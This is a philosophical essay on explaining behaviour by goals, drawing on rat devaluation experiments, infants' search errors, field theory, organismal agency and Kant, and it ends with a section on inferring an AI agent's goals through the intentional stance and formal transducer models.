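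Before the pellets became disgusting, all these rats seemed to be pressing to get food. That was a good explanation of the pressing for the rats with less training. For the rats with more training, it explained well how they had come to press, but we could no longer use it to predict what would make them stop.

The illness came from the injection, and the pellets were as nourishing as ever, so working for them would still have helped a hungry rat survive. The rats with less training pressed less because their evaluation of the pellets had changed, much as the woman who wants a child might stop taking folic acid because of a laboratory's mistake.

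Another experiment separates an animal's needs from its evaluation of food. In 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry and the lever no longer delivered food. Rats that had only eaten this food when hungry kept pressing at about the same rate as rats that were still hungry. Those that had previously eaten it when they weren't hungry pressed less. Reduced hunger did not lower the pressing by itself, because the rats first had to learn, by eating the food, that it was less attractive when they weren't hungry.

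### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Psychologists call behaviour a *habit* if it is insensitive to devaluation, and many have assumed that enough repetition will turn any action into a habit. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in people who pressed buttons for snacks. Those who trained for one day pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who trained for three days did not.

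Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. Two were attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment, two used versions of a task in which people act to avoid something unpleasant, and one used a task that tests whether people can hold back a response once its outcome has lost its value. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

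This means that we cannot assume a well-practised action has become a habit, though it does not show that people have no habits. A few days in a laboratory are short compared with years of typing the same password, and someone who has just heard that an outcome is now worthless may be paying unusually close attention. Even in rats, habit formation depends on more than the amount of training. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, while rats trained with only one action did not.

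### Combining a goal with knowledge

If a rat does represent the pellets, the representation must work together with what the rat knows. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that this interaction is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. When she learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she adds it to her training, although nobody has ever rewarded her for stretching. Similarly, the rats in the devaluation experiments had learned that pressing produced pellets and, separately, that the pellets were paired with illness. They then pressed less, although no press had ever been followed by illness.

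Combining goals is different from combining the behaviours they produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, so its path curves to one side. If the small piece is instead pink and on the other side, the path curves the other way. If we average the two paths, the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If we combine the goals instead, the rat plans a new route that collects all three. So an animal that can act sensibly on a combination of goals it has never had before probably has more than a stock of learned movements.

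The same paper discusses intermediate goals, which can lead a person away from the distal goal they are supposed to serve. Suppose a runner gives herself a point for every minute by which she beats the previous day's time, with no penalty for a slower run. If her times over five days are 50, 49, 50, 49 and 50 minutes, she earns two points without getting any faster. She could go on like this forever. If she also loses a point for every minute by which she is slower, the daily changes cancel out:

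total points = first time − last time

She now scores zero over the five days and can gain points only by really improving. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 1999, showing what form such intermediate rewards must take to avoid changing which behaviour is best overall.

The runner has the same distal goal in both versions, but only the first gives her a reason to run slowly every other day. To explain why she is jogging today, we need to know which scoring method she is using.

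Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists distinguish a sentence's grammar from what it says. On their account, a goal's meaning is roughly which ways of behaving it favours over others. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same, but the second may be easier to plan with, since starting from a dish to cook is easier than starting from all the restaurants to avoid. So even an exact account of what someone's goal favours can leave open how the goal guides her.

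The devaluation experiments show that pressing depends on the current value of the food. This dependence makes the explanation informative, because it implies that changing the food's value will change the pressing, which was not true of Adams's overtrained rats. A sceptic could say that the experiments show only this dependence, and may be right that calling it a "representation" adds little.

### From a drink to a whole way of life

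Most actions serve several goals at once. Barandiaran and Rama describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in her favourite type of glass. She has two nearer goals, getting the drink and getting the glass, and must achieve both. She can get the drink in several ways, and tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop before she finds some at a café. Then she looks for the glass in the kitchen cupboard and finds it by the sink.

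In Barandiaran and Rama's account, goals form levels, and each goal is a means to one above it. If one means fails, the agent tries another. If every means fails, the goal itself has failed, and the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal above it. For example, a party guest who wants ginger ale to help her feel at ease might drink iced tea instead if she can't find any. The lowest level consists of movements with no means below them, such as the tiny eye movements we make while looking at something. Barandiaran and Rama grant that real behaviour is less orderly than this, since one action often serves several goals that partly conflict.

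At the top is self-maintenance. They apply the organisational account to behaviour, so the agent maintains its web of habits and skills as well as its life. A habit makes itself more likely each time the agent acts on it, as flowing water deepens the riverbed that guides it. They compare a single habit to a parasite. Habits make up an agent with an identity to preserve only when many of them depend on one another.

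For behaviour to be goal-directed in their sense, it must meet three requirements:

1. **Initiation.** The goal must begin to shape the behaviour. If you find a 50-euro note while out walking, your walk was not directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is.
2. **Modulated execution.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, as when a walker adjusts to small stones underfoot, and to use another method if something blocks the first, as when she takes another road to the shop.
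3. **Meaningful termination.** Success must lead the agent to stop and go on to something else. Failure must also make a difference. The agent may adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense in view of the goals above.

The second requirement covers the older conditions of persistence and plasticity. The third is a useful addition because it concerns what happens after a failure. Repeating an action can be sensible, as when you knock several times on a door, but a broken washing machine that runs the same programme over and over is not trying again. The overtrained rats seem to do poorly on this requirement, since a pellet they would refuse to eat could hardly complete the action. However, the requirements depend heavily on what an agent *would* do in other circumstances, so the account has some of the problems with counterfactuals that Tugby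 describes.

### The baby who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An adult shows a toy to a baby eight to twelve months old and hides it in place A, and the baby finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy in place B while the baby watches. If the baby has to wait a few seconds, it often goes to A again.

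Babies make the error more often after more rounds at A. The wait needed to produce it increases with age, from about three seconds at eight months to about five at ten months, and babies usually stop making the error around twelve months. They do better if they search standing up after sitting in the earlier rounds. When the task only requires them to look, they don't reliably make the error.

According to Barandiaran and Rama, the baby's behaviour is goal-directed even when it goes to the wrong place. They point out that the baby starts to search, and they cite experiments in which babies changed direction when their target moved. After a failed search, babies look more at the people around them, as if surprised. Many repeat the mistake for several rounds and then search correctly at B. Experimental psychologists told the two philosophers that babies sometimes go straight from A to B after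 a failure, but the philosophers found little published research on what babies do immediately after failing.

Following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, they explain the error as a conflict between two tendencies. The baby's memory of its earlier movements draws it towards A, while its short-term memory of seeing the toy disappear draws it towards B. The short-term memory fades during the wait, so the movement memory has the stronger effect, and the baby's looking and crawling are then badly coordinated. This explanation fits the experiments well, because more rounds at A strengthen the movement memory, and a change of posture probably makes it less relevant.

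The goals in this explanation are getting to A, grasping the toy and playing with it. According to a footnote, the baby may also want to please the adult. Nothing in the explanation refers to maintaining the baby's whole web of habits. If playing with this toy contributed nothing to that web, a baby with the same memories in the same posture would still go to A.

Goals in the middle of a hierarchy explain behaviour better than the top goal does. The party guest walks to the café because she wants ginger ale in particular. If she were only thirsty, she would have drunk tap water. Her wish to feel at ease explains why she would accept iced tea. In each case, changing the higher goal would change what she does. It is much less clear how we could change only the top goal, self-maintenance. If she stopped thinking of herself as someone who drinks ginger ale, she might well stay at the party. But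 that would be a change to one of her habits, and it could explain why she stayed without any mention of self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and Rama might reply that this treats self-maintenance as an extra part of the system, which they explicitly say it isn't. On their view, it is the way all the habits support one another, so it is present in every action. This is consistent, but it makes it harder to say what self-maintenance explains in addition to the habits. They also can't rely on the fact that habits reinforce themselves. Each trip to A makes the next one more likely, but a habit can reinforce itself while damaging the rest of a person's life, as heavy drinking does.

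The top level may still be useful as a standard, since it would let us say that heavy drinking is bad for the drinker even when each drink achieves its immediate goal. Marek McGann's *Enactive theorists do it on purpose* (2007) had already questioned how far self-maintenance can account for people's goals. It discusses the enactive approach, which treats thinking as something a living creature does by acting in its environment. McGann noted that defenders of this approach based purpose on biological self-production but had no account of goals that also covered people's social and cultural activities. Barandiaran and Rama's middle levels help fill that gap, and most of their explanations of what people do depend on those levels.

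### Following the sun

A sunflower can follow the sun across the sky without representing it. McShea and Babcock (2024) use this example in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* to illustrate their *field theory*. They grant that mechanisms inside the plant control how its head moves from moment to moment. But those mechanisms contain no information about where the sun is. That information comes from the sunlight, which surrounds the plant all day. If a passing animal bends the stem the wrong way, the light is still there to guide the head back.

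Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define a field broadly as a large physical structure that acts on something inside it but not part of it. For example, the earth's magnetic field guides sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched, and clouds of Arctic mosquitoes drive caribou herds towards places with fewer mosquitoes.

A field can explain persistence and plasticity because it is present wherever the thing it guides starts or strays. For example, a watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself when it runs slow, whereas a mechanical watch stays slow until somebody resets it. Like an explanation by feedback, this one needs no influence from the future, because the field already covers the whole route.

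The most direct evidence comes from dung beetles. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe experiments in which beetles lost their way after researchers fitted them with small caps that blocked their view of the sky. Some species steer by the Milky Way on clear, moonless nights.

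An obvious objection is that the mechanism inside the organism determines how it responds to a field. If you light a mustard seedling from one side, its shoot bends towards the light and its root bends away. The light is the same for both, so the difference must come from the plant. Similarly, when the air around a thermostat's sensor is at 18 °C, the heater comes on if the dial is set to 20 °C and stays off if it is set to 15 °C. The sensor detects the present temperature of the air, but the target temperature is set on the dial.

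The beetles raise the same problem. Babcock and McShea write that only the light in the sky carries information about where the dung pile is and which way leads away from it. But the sky is the same whether the pile is to the beetle's north or its south. The sky provides a fixed reference, like a compass. Beetles leaving the same pile under the same sky set off in different directions, and each then keeps to its own. To explain why a particular beetle is heading east, we have to mention the direction it chose at the start and some record of that direction in its brain.

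Babcock and McShea accept part of the objection. They say that knowing a field's properties is not enough to tell whether something inside it will be goal-directed, and that we have to examine that thing's internal mechanisms. For example, most things in the Milky Way do not steer by it. Babcock and McShea still insist that "it is always and only the field that directs".

The concession seems right, but the insistence seems too strong. Whether we should cite the field or the mechanism depends on what we want to explain. The sun's position better explains why a sunflower faced east this morning and west this afternoon, since the plant's internal machinery may be much the same at both times. But the light doesn't explain why the shoot bends towards it while the root bends away, so there we should cite the mechanism.

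Even the sunflower depends less on the sun than the example suggests. The abstract *Field goals* claims that without the sun's rays the head would stop moving, but young sunflowers swing back towards the east at night. In 2016, Hagop Atamian and colleagues reported that plants that had been tracking the sun outdoors kept swinging from side to side for several days under a fixed, constant light. An internal daily clock helps to drive the movement. Mature sunflowers mostly stop tracking and face east, although the sun still crosses the sky.

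Field theorists could reply that the clock is a field within the plant. McShea and Babcock say that fields can be inside an organism as long as they surround the smaller parts they guide, and they give daily rhythms as an example. They also suggest that a person's desire to post a letter is a field of activity in the brain, which surrounds the parts that control her movements and steers her back to the post office after a chat with a neighbour. They call this speculative and say it lacks positive evidence. It is also unclear why the desire would have to be *larger* than the parts it guides. The size of the magnetic field matters for the turtle because the turtle travels through it, but a desire moves with the person who has it. A small group of cells could also steer her back if it stayed active during the chat and had connections to the right places.

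### Which answer fits which system

These explanations are compatible, and an animal's behaviour may require more than one. Fields explain the most about systems that go wherever an outside signal leads, such as a turtle crossing an ocean or a bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient. Representations explain the pressing of Adams's less-trained rats and much of what people do. Nested goals are most useful for explaining cases where failure leads to a different method or aim, as with the party guest and, to some extent, the baby. None of them explains well why an overtrained rat presses for food it would refuse. The best explanation is probably the connection left by its training.

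Explaining the behaviour by an external field still leaves the distal goal out of the explanation. A straight path helps a beetle keep its dung from thieves, and so feed itself or its young. But researchers often test beetles one at a time in an arena with no thieves, and the beetles still roll their balls away in straight lines, because the path depends on the sky whether or not there are thieves nearby.

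In a hierarchy, a distal goal helps to explain a movement if changing that goal would alter the choice of means at every level below it, down to the movement itself. The guest's wish to feel at ease meets this condition, although it is several steps away from opening a refrigerator. So a remote goal can still explain what someone is doing. Self-maintenance has not yet been shown to meet this condition.

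Survival can explain local behaviour most clearly when the agent represents it as a goal. Wanting a pellet does not mean that a rat wants to survive, and Balleine's rats kept pressing when they no longer needed the food. But people can represent distal goals, as the woman taking folic acid did, and survival can be one of them. A man may refuse a cigarette tonight because he wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up.

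## Is it circular to explain goal-directedness by a goal?

Suppose a man refuses a cigarette, and his wife explains that he wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up. Asked how she knows, she says that he keeps refusing cigarettes. Her answers sound circular because her evidence for the goal is the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Sceptics make the same charge against biologists who say that a bacterium swims towards sugar because its goal is to find food, when their only reason for attributing that goal is that it swims towards sugar.

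The wife uses "because" in two senses, so her answers aren't really circular. The man's wish causes his refusals, and his refusals are her evidence for the wish. Astronomers reason the same way when they say a galaxy's light is reddened because the galaxy is moving away, and that they know it is moving away because its light is reddened. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" and saw nothing wrong with them.

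But his wish to quit smoking has to be something more than his refusals of cigarettes. We can tell that it is, because we could find out that she is wrong about the wish. For example, he might have refused only because he had bet a friend that he could last until Christmas, in which case he would take a cigarette on Boxing Day.

### Circles in explanations, definitions and causes

An explanation is circular if it explains a fact by that same fact, or by something that depends on it. A definition is circular if it relies on the term it defines. Tugby found a circle of this second kind in the case of the dog at the cave door, where we had to know the dog's goal before we could say which conditions were ideal. Causal processes can also be circular, in that their effects help to keep them going. For example, the heart supplies the lungs with blood, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen.

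Causal circles are common and usually harmless, but a circular definition is a fault if the aim is to say what goals are without mentioning goals, as Nagel hoped to do. The circularity matters less to someone who only wants to use the word "goal" in explanations. Chemists, for example, explained a great deal by citing acids before they agreed on what an acid was.

A circle in an explanation is more serious. The standard example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a *dormitive virtue*, a power to bring sleep. But this power is just whatever it is about opium that makes people sleep, so the answer doesn't explain how opium works.

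The answer isn't completely empty, though, because it places the cause in the opium and not in the syrup the doctor mixed it with or the patient's trust in the doctor. A trial with syrup alone could have proved it wrong. It left open what in the opium causes sleep, which chemists began to work out in the early nineteenth century, when they isolated morphine. Citing a goal can serve as a placeholder in the same way. It implies that something about the system, and not just luck, keeps bringing it to this outcome, but we still have to find out what.

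Sometimes a goal explanation is more than a placeholder. "The rat presses the lever because it wants the pellets" would be empty if wanting the pellets just meant pressing the lever. But Adams's devaluation test showed that this explanation was true of the rats with less training and false of the overtrained ones, so it isn't true by definition.

### The charge against organisms as agents

Several biologists and philosophers now hold that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is an agent, and that its agency explains things that mechanisms and natural selection do not. DiFrisco and Gawne reject this in *Biological agency* (2025, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*). They argue that the capacity for goal-directed behaviour does not explain any biological phenomenon. Biologists have to explain the capacity itself, and outside human thought they explain it by natural selection.

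One of their examples is wound healing. If we say that a cut heals because the body pursues the goal of healing, an experimenter has nothing to vary, since nobody can remove the goal and see what happens. We also can't predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms. Biologists instead explain healing by the signals that start clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells, and by the feedback between these stages.

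DiFrisco and Gawne use the example of a stem cell to make the charge of circularity. A stem cell can develop into a more specialised cell, and if it does, we may say this was its goal. But if it dies instead, they ask, was dying its goal? They conclude that a goal can explain something only if we can link the goal to some detectable feature of the system other than what it ends up doing.

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people meet this condition, because people can report what they want. Both allow that some other animals with complex nervous systems may represent goals. DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used to talk about human behaviour. He and Gawne think that for yeast or ferns, being goal-directed is just being adapted.

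They use the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, to show why a biologist needs to appeal to natural selection here. The males mate so frantically that they become anaemic and bleed internally, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. If we judged by what seems good for the animal, we would call this mating behaviour self-destructive. To find out whether it is adaptive, a biologist has to check whether males that mate this way leave more offspring than males that don't.

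The demand for a detectable feature seems right, but it is easier to meet than DiFrisco and Gawne suggest. A thermostat's dial is such a feature. We can read it before the heater has done anything, and turning it changes the temperature the room returns to. The thermostat has no mind, and natural selection did not build it. So an organism without a brain might also have some internal feature that determines what its behaviour is directed toward.

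Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, looks for a measurable sign of goal-directedness in delayed gratification. Roughly, a system delays gratification if it gives up something in the short term to reach a better result later. A dog that runs away from its food to get round a fence does this, while a ball in a bowl only rolls downhill. This is a useful test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, but it doesn't tell us what the goal is, because we need some idea of what the dog wants before we can call running away from the food a sacrifice.

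### Is agency an explanation or a phenomenon?

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball says that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken what kind of thing agency is. He thinks "agency" names a phenomenon, as "photosynthesis" does. A botanist can say that a leaf photosynthesises and still explain this by light absorption and electron transfer. This is a good defence of the word, but it gives up the claim that DiFrisco and Gawne mainly attack, since they also say that goal-directedness is something to be explained.

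Ball also objects that natural selection doesn't explain how goal-directedness works. We wouldn't explain vision by selection and leave out optics. Selection may lead us to expect that foxes chase hares, but we can't use it to predict which way the hare will turn. And if a fox ignores a hare because it is well fed or busy with its cubs, we can call that adaptive too.

This objection would be decisive against someone who explained a trait only by natural selection, but DiFrisco and Gawne use mechanisms to explain how the trait works. Still, Ball points out that an appeal to adaptation can become as empty as the dormitive virtue if every possible behaviour counts as adaptive. Counting antechinus offspring avoids this problem because the count could show that the mating behaviour is not adaptive.

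Ball replies to the charge of circularity that a fox's goal is to catch the hare whether or not it succeeds, and that the brain circuits governing the chase are detectable. He says much the same about a phage pursuing a bacterium. The phage is a poor example, because phages are viruses that can't propel themselves and meet bacteria by chance. A neutrophil, a white blood cell that chases bacteria, would be a better one. Its receptors and internal signals are detectable, but once we have described them, it is unclear what the goal adds to the explanation of the chase. The word "goal" may still be useful for grouping the neutrophil with the fox, so that biologists can ask what the two have in common.

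### Goals as stored settings

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues want goals to explain more than this. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) grant that a physical mechanism always underlies goal-directed activity, and that simple cases such as homeostasis (keeping a bodily variable steady) may need no talk of agency. But they want explanations to lead to new discoveries and better control, and they argue that knowing the mechanisms in detail often wasn't enough to produce the results they cite.

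Levin and Resnik mention an experiment in which researchers treated the stump of a frog's leg for 24 hours, and a leg then grew for a year and a half. They take such a large result from such a small intervention as a sign that the researchers were dealing with the system at the right level. But a small cause can have a large effect without any goal, as when a match burns down a forest. Better evidence of a goal is that regrowth can depend on what is missing. A salamander that loses part of a limb regrows about the right amount and stops, whereas a fire doesn't stop when the forest reaches a particular shape.

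Their most interesting proposal is that tissues store their goals as settings that experimenters can rewrite. Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. In 2010, Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues reported that after they briefly blocked the connections between the cells of such pieces, some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered their genes. So the treatment had left a lasting change in the tissue that affected the shape the worm would rebuild.

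Levin and Resnik think the tissue holds an electrical pattern that records what it should build after an injury. If they are right, researchers could measure the pattern before they cut the worm, much as we can read a thermostat's dial before the heater comes on. The goal would then be a detectable feature separate from the outcome, which is what DiFrisco and Gawne demand. The pattern would still seem to be part of the mechanism, but it would act as a setting. It would not show whether a worm ought to have two heads, because a two-headed worm has reached its new setting. We would need some other standard to say that the worm has gone wrong.

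Levin and Resnik also give a much broader definition, on which a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory or behavioural science let us predict and control it well. This definition makes the explanation circular again. Saying that the tissue grew a head because it had that goal would then mean that it grew a head because we can predict it well by treating it as having the goal. But our successful predictions can't have made the cells grow, though the stored pattern might explain why they did.

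### Useful shorthand

Bourrat and Barron give another reason to distinguish whether it is useful to attribute a goal to a system from whether the system has one. Hearts and genes both fail their test for having goals. Yet it is useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood, and biologists often treat a gene *as if* it were trying to make as many copies of itself as possible.

Bourrat and Barron think explanations of this kind have advantages. A step-by-step account of a mechanism has to stop where experimental knowledge runs out, but biologists can propose a goal before they know the mechanism. If the proposal is right, the system should have certain other properties, which they can test for.

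But the shorthand leaves things out, sometimes the most important ones. In the 1960s, V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained some animal behaviour by its benefit to the group, including restraint in breeding that kept a population from exhausting its food. Saying that the restraint was "for the good of the group" seemed to explain it, but his critics pointed out that he had neglected selection among individuals. An animal that bred without restraint would usually leave more descendants than its restrained neighbours, so the restraint would tend to disappear.

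Bourrat and Barron's position is the most reasonable one for working biologists. They treat a goal explanation as a good placeholder and judge it by what it leads biologists to find. This avoids circularity as long as nobody mistakes the placeholder for a description of the mechanism.

Some defenders of organismal agency would find this too weak. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether we could replace explanations that cite an organism's purposes without losing anything. Stags lock antlers to gain access to mates, and natural selection explains why they want mates, since stags that didn't compete passed on fewer genes. But explaining where a purpose came from doesn't remove it from the explanation of the fight. Desmond and Huneman conclude that biology can't do without agency. However, they follow Kant in denying that agency belongs to the world the way mass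 does. In their view, rational beings can't avoid seeing organisms as agents.

Fulda sets a higher standard for a naturalistic account of agency, which must give agency a place among causes as well as show that explanations need it. Desmond and Huneman show only that explanations need agency, which leaves them open to the charge of circularity. If the stag's purpose comes from how we have to judge the stag, it is hard to see how that purpose could help explain why he lowered his head.

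### A thing that is cause and effect of itself

Kant called an organism a *natural purpose* and described it as "both cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree, which builds its own tissue, produces other trees of its kind, and has leaves and a trunk that depend on each other. A watch also has parts that fit together for the sake of the whole, but its wheels don't make one another, and the plan of the whole was in the watchmaker's mind. In a natural purpose, the parts must produce one another and so make up the whole, and the whole must determine the form and arrangement of the parts.

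Kant doubted that we could understand this dependence of parts on the whole as an ordinary mechanism. Thomas Teufel, whose argument Cuciniello sets out, thinks that mechanism rules it out. He assumes that a whole stays the same only if its parts do. He also assumes that the parts make up the whole at any given moment, while the whole does not make up the parts. He then states three requirements for anyone who wants to fit Kant's idea into a mechanical world:

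1. The whole must exist before the parts it affects.
2. The whole that affects the parts must be the same as the whole that the parts go on to make up.
3. Nothing may be both the cause and the effect of its own effects.

Suppose your body in January helps to produce cells that make up your body in June. If the two bodies are the same thing, your body is an effect of the cells it produced, which violates the third requirement. If they are different things, one has produced the other and nothing has caused itself, which violates the second. We could keep the second and third requirements by saying that the whole that acts as a cause is something other than the sum of its parts, but this gives up the first, which concerned a whole made of parts. Teufel also sees no acceptable candidate for what else the whole could be.

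Peter McLaughlin suggested treating the body as a whole that extends through time, so that the whole at one moment shapes its parts at a later moment, and those parts then make up the same whole again. Teufel objects that a whole whose parts have changed would be the same in name only. Cuciniello relies here on the organisational theorists' idea that the relations between the parts stay the same while the cells are replaced.

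We can test this reply on a committee that fills its own vacancies. After twenty years, none of the original members may be left, yet the committee has carried on under the same rules, and each group of members has chosen its successors. We can check from the minutes that it is the same committee in more than name. But no member had to choose himself. The same arrangement recurs along a chain of events that never loops back on itself. Heartbeats work the same way. A beat now helps keep the lungs alive, and the lungs help make later beats possible, but no beat helps cause itself.

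The relations alone are not enough, though, because two different sparrows may have hearts and lungs related in just the same way. A sparrow is the same bird it was yesterday partly because its present organisation grew out of yesterday's. DiFrisco, who criticises agency in his work with Gawne, defended a condition of this kind, *organisational continuity*, in earlier work with Matteo Mossio. But once we add continuity, Teufel can say that we are describing an ordinary mechanism that lasts a long time.

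The organisational reply therefore shows that an organism can coherently be said to maintain itself. It does not show that the whole is a cause in addition to the parts and their relations, and Cuciniello does not claim that it is. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that no experiment could reveal such a cause, because nobody can alter a whole organism without altering some of its parts or properties. Even the daily rhythm of a mammal's whole body depends largely on one small group of neurons in its brain.

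Whether this causal circle makes an *explanation* circular depends on how we treat time. "The heart beats because the lungs work, and the lungs work because the heart beats" explains neither if both halves describe the same state of the body. If we add the times, each beat has an earlier cause. Cuciniello defends leaving the times out and treating the whole network as a single block. This describes the pattern well, but an explanation of a particular heartbeat needs the times. Even with them, the chain of causes doesn't explain why the chain exists.

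### Dividing the work

The charge of circularity is strongest when we expect a goal to set the standard of success, produce the behaviour, and explain why the behaviour so often succeeds. We can avoid the circularity by using the goal only as the standard. A mechanism then explains the behaviour, and a third factor explains why the mechanism tends to meet the standard.

DiFrisco and Gawne mention a case that shows how this works. Some insects that breed in water also lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Ecologists call this an *ecological trap*, because a signal that used to be reliable now leads the animal to a bad habitat. We can explain the insects' behaviour in four steps:

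1. State the standard without relying on the behaviour we want to explain. The eggs should end up in water, because laying eggs in water is what helped the insect's ancestors to leave offspring.
2. Describe the mechanism without relying on the standard. The insect is drawn to light that has become horizontally polarised by reflection, which means that its waves vibrate mainly from side to side. Ponds reflect light of this kind, and so do shiny cars.
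3. Compare the two. At a pond the behaviour meets the standard, and in a car park it does not.
4. Explain why the mechanism tends to meet the standard. Before there were cars and windows, surfaces that reflected light in this way were nearly always water, and insects that responded to them left more offspring.

None of these steps explains the egg-laying by itself. The light explains why the insect lays here now, and its ancestors' success explains why it responds to the light. In either place, the behaviour could have met the standard or failed to meet it, so the standard isn't just a redescription of the behaviour.

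The third factor need not be natural selection. On the organisational account it is self-maintenance, and for a machine it is design:

| System | Standard | What produces the behaviour | Why it tends to meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | Eggs end up in water | A response to polarised light | Selection favoured ancestors with this response |
| Heart | The body gets enough blood | Electrical signals that make the muscle contract | A heart that pumps too little soon loses its own supply of oxygen |
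| House heater | The room stays at 20 °C | A switch that responds to the sensor | An engineer chose the parts for this purpose |

Under this division, we can still cite goals when we explain behaviour. The man's wish to see his grandchildren grow up is part of the mechanism, because it helps produce his refusal, and we can find out about it in other ways. The dependence of means on ends that Walsh and Fulda emphasise can also be part of the mechanism, when the behaviour would change if the goal did.

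### How the circle can return

The division fails if we derive the standard from the behaviour. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* defines a goal as the situation towards which an agent's action leads, and concludes that we can ascribe goals by observing what organisms do. If we applied this definition to a single act, an insect that laid its eggs on a car would have had the goal of laying them on a car. It could never make a mistake, and its goal could not explain where it laid them.

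Inferring the goal from many acts isn't circular, because it lets us make predictions that may be wrong. If we watch the insect at a hundred ponds, we can predict what it will do at the next one. But if we watch it at a hundred ponds and a hundred cars, we would conclude that its goal is to lay eggs on shiny surfaces. This describes well what the insect responds to, but it gives us no reason to call laying eggs on cars a mistake.

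We can also accidentally include the standard in our description of the mechanism. Ball points out that biologists speak of error correction when cells copy their DNA, and that there can be no errors without a goal. If we say that an enzyme removes a base *because it is an error*, we have used the standard to explain the chemistry. It is safer to say that the enzyme is more likely to remove a base that doesn't pair properly with the one on the opposite strand. That explains the removal, and we can then use the standard to call the badly paired base an error. Phrases such as "detects food" and "recognises danger" carry the same risk.

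The explanation can also be circular in a less obvious way, when the standard and the third factor have the same source. Selected-effect theorists take the standard from past selection. On that choice of standard, the insects' ancestors must have laid eggs in the right place often enough to be favoured, so selection can't explain this as a further fact. But selection can help to explain why *today's* insects tend to succeed, because they might not have inherited the response, or there might have been so many cars that it usually led them to the wrong place.

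Self-maintenance has a similar limit. If continuing to exist is the standard of success, every organism we can observe has met it so far, because the ones that failed are gone. A living heart has pumped well enough to survive until now, so to learn more we have to ask what would happen if it pumped less, and how soon the damage would reach the heart itself.

Design avoids both problems, since an engineer can decide what a heater should do before it exists, and the heater she builds may fail to do it. But this explains the heater by citing the engineer's goal, and her own behaviour is goal-directed too. The explanation isn't circular, because her goal and the heater's behaviour are different things, and we can look for evidence of her goal in her drawings and in the parts she rejected. Her goal still needs explaining, though, and to explain how she came to be able to pursue one, we have to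 look at brains, which nobody designed.

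## Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour and its internals

An engineer who builds a heater knows what she wants it to do and which parts do it, but the engineers who train a language model, a program that reads and writes text, know much less about how it works. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program. Companies now also let these programs act, for example by operating other software, and researchers call the result an *agent*. People can't look up an agent's goals in its design, so they have to infer them from its behaviour or its internals.

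### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential account of when we may attribute goals to a system is based on the *intentional stance*, in which we predict the system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with his physical stance, which relies on the system's physical properties, and his design stance, which relies on how it is meant to work. To predict a chess program's next move, for example, we could calculate the currents in its chips or study its code, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move.

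Dennett holds that attributing a goal to a system is justified as far as it helps us predict what the system does, even if we haven't found a desire inside it. This suits people who study machines with obscure inner workings, but it rules out very few goals. Abel and colleagues point out that we could treat a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met the same problem around 2000, when they studied how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome brings a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so that reward fits any behaviour.

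### A goal for every thermostat

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats this problem mathematically, describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. A *transducer* produces an output according to a probability distribution, takes in an input, and becomes a new transducer, whose distribution may be different. A *policy* is a transducer that takes in sensor readings and produces actions. For example, a thermostat's policy covers what it would do after any series of temperatures.

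A *teleo-environment* takes in actions and produces sensor readings, along with a signal for success or no success that the system can't detect. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. If no other policy would do better than the system's in a given teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues allow us to treat the system as having the goal and beliefs which that environment represents. The teleo-environment stands for the world the system "believes" it is in, so it need not resemble the real one.

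Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, because in an environment where no policy ever succeeds, all policies are equally good and therefore optimal. This interpretation is trivial, since it fits a rock as well as a chess champion. We might therefore look for an environment in which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour.

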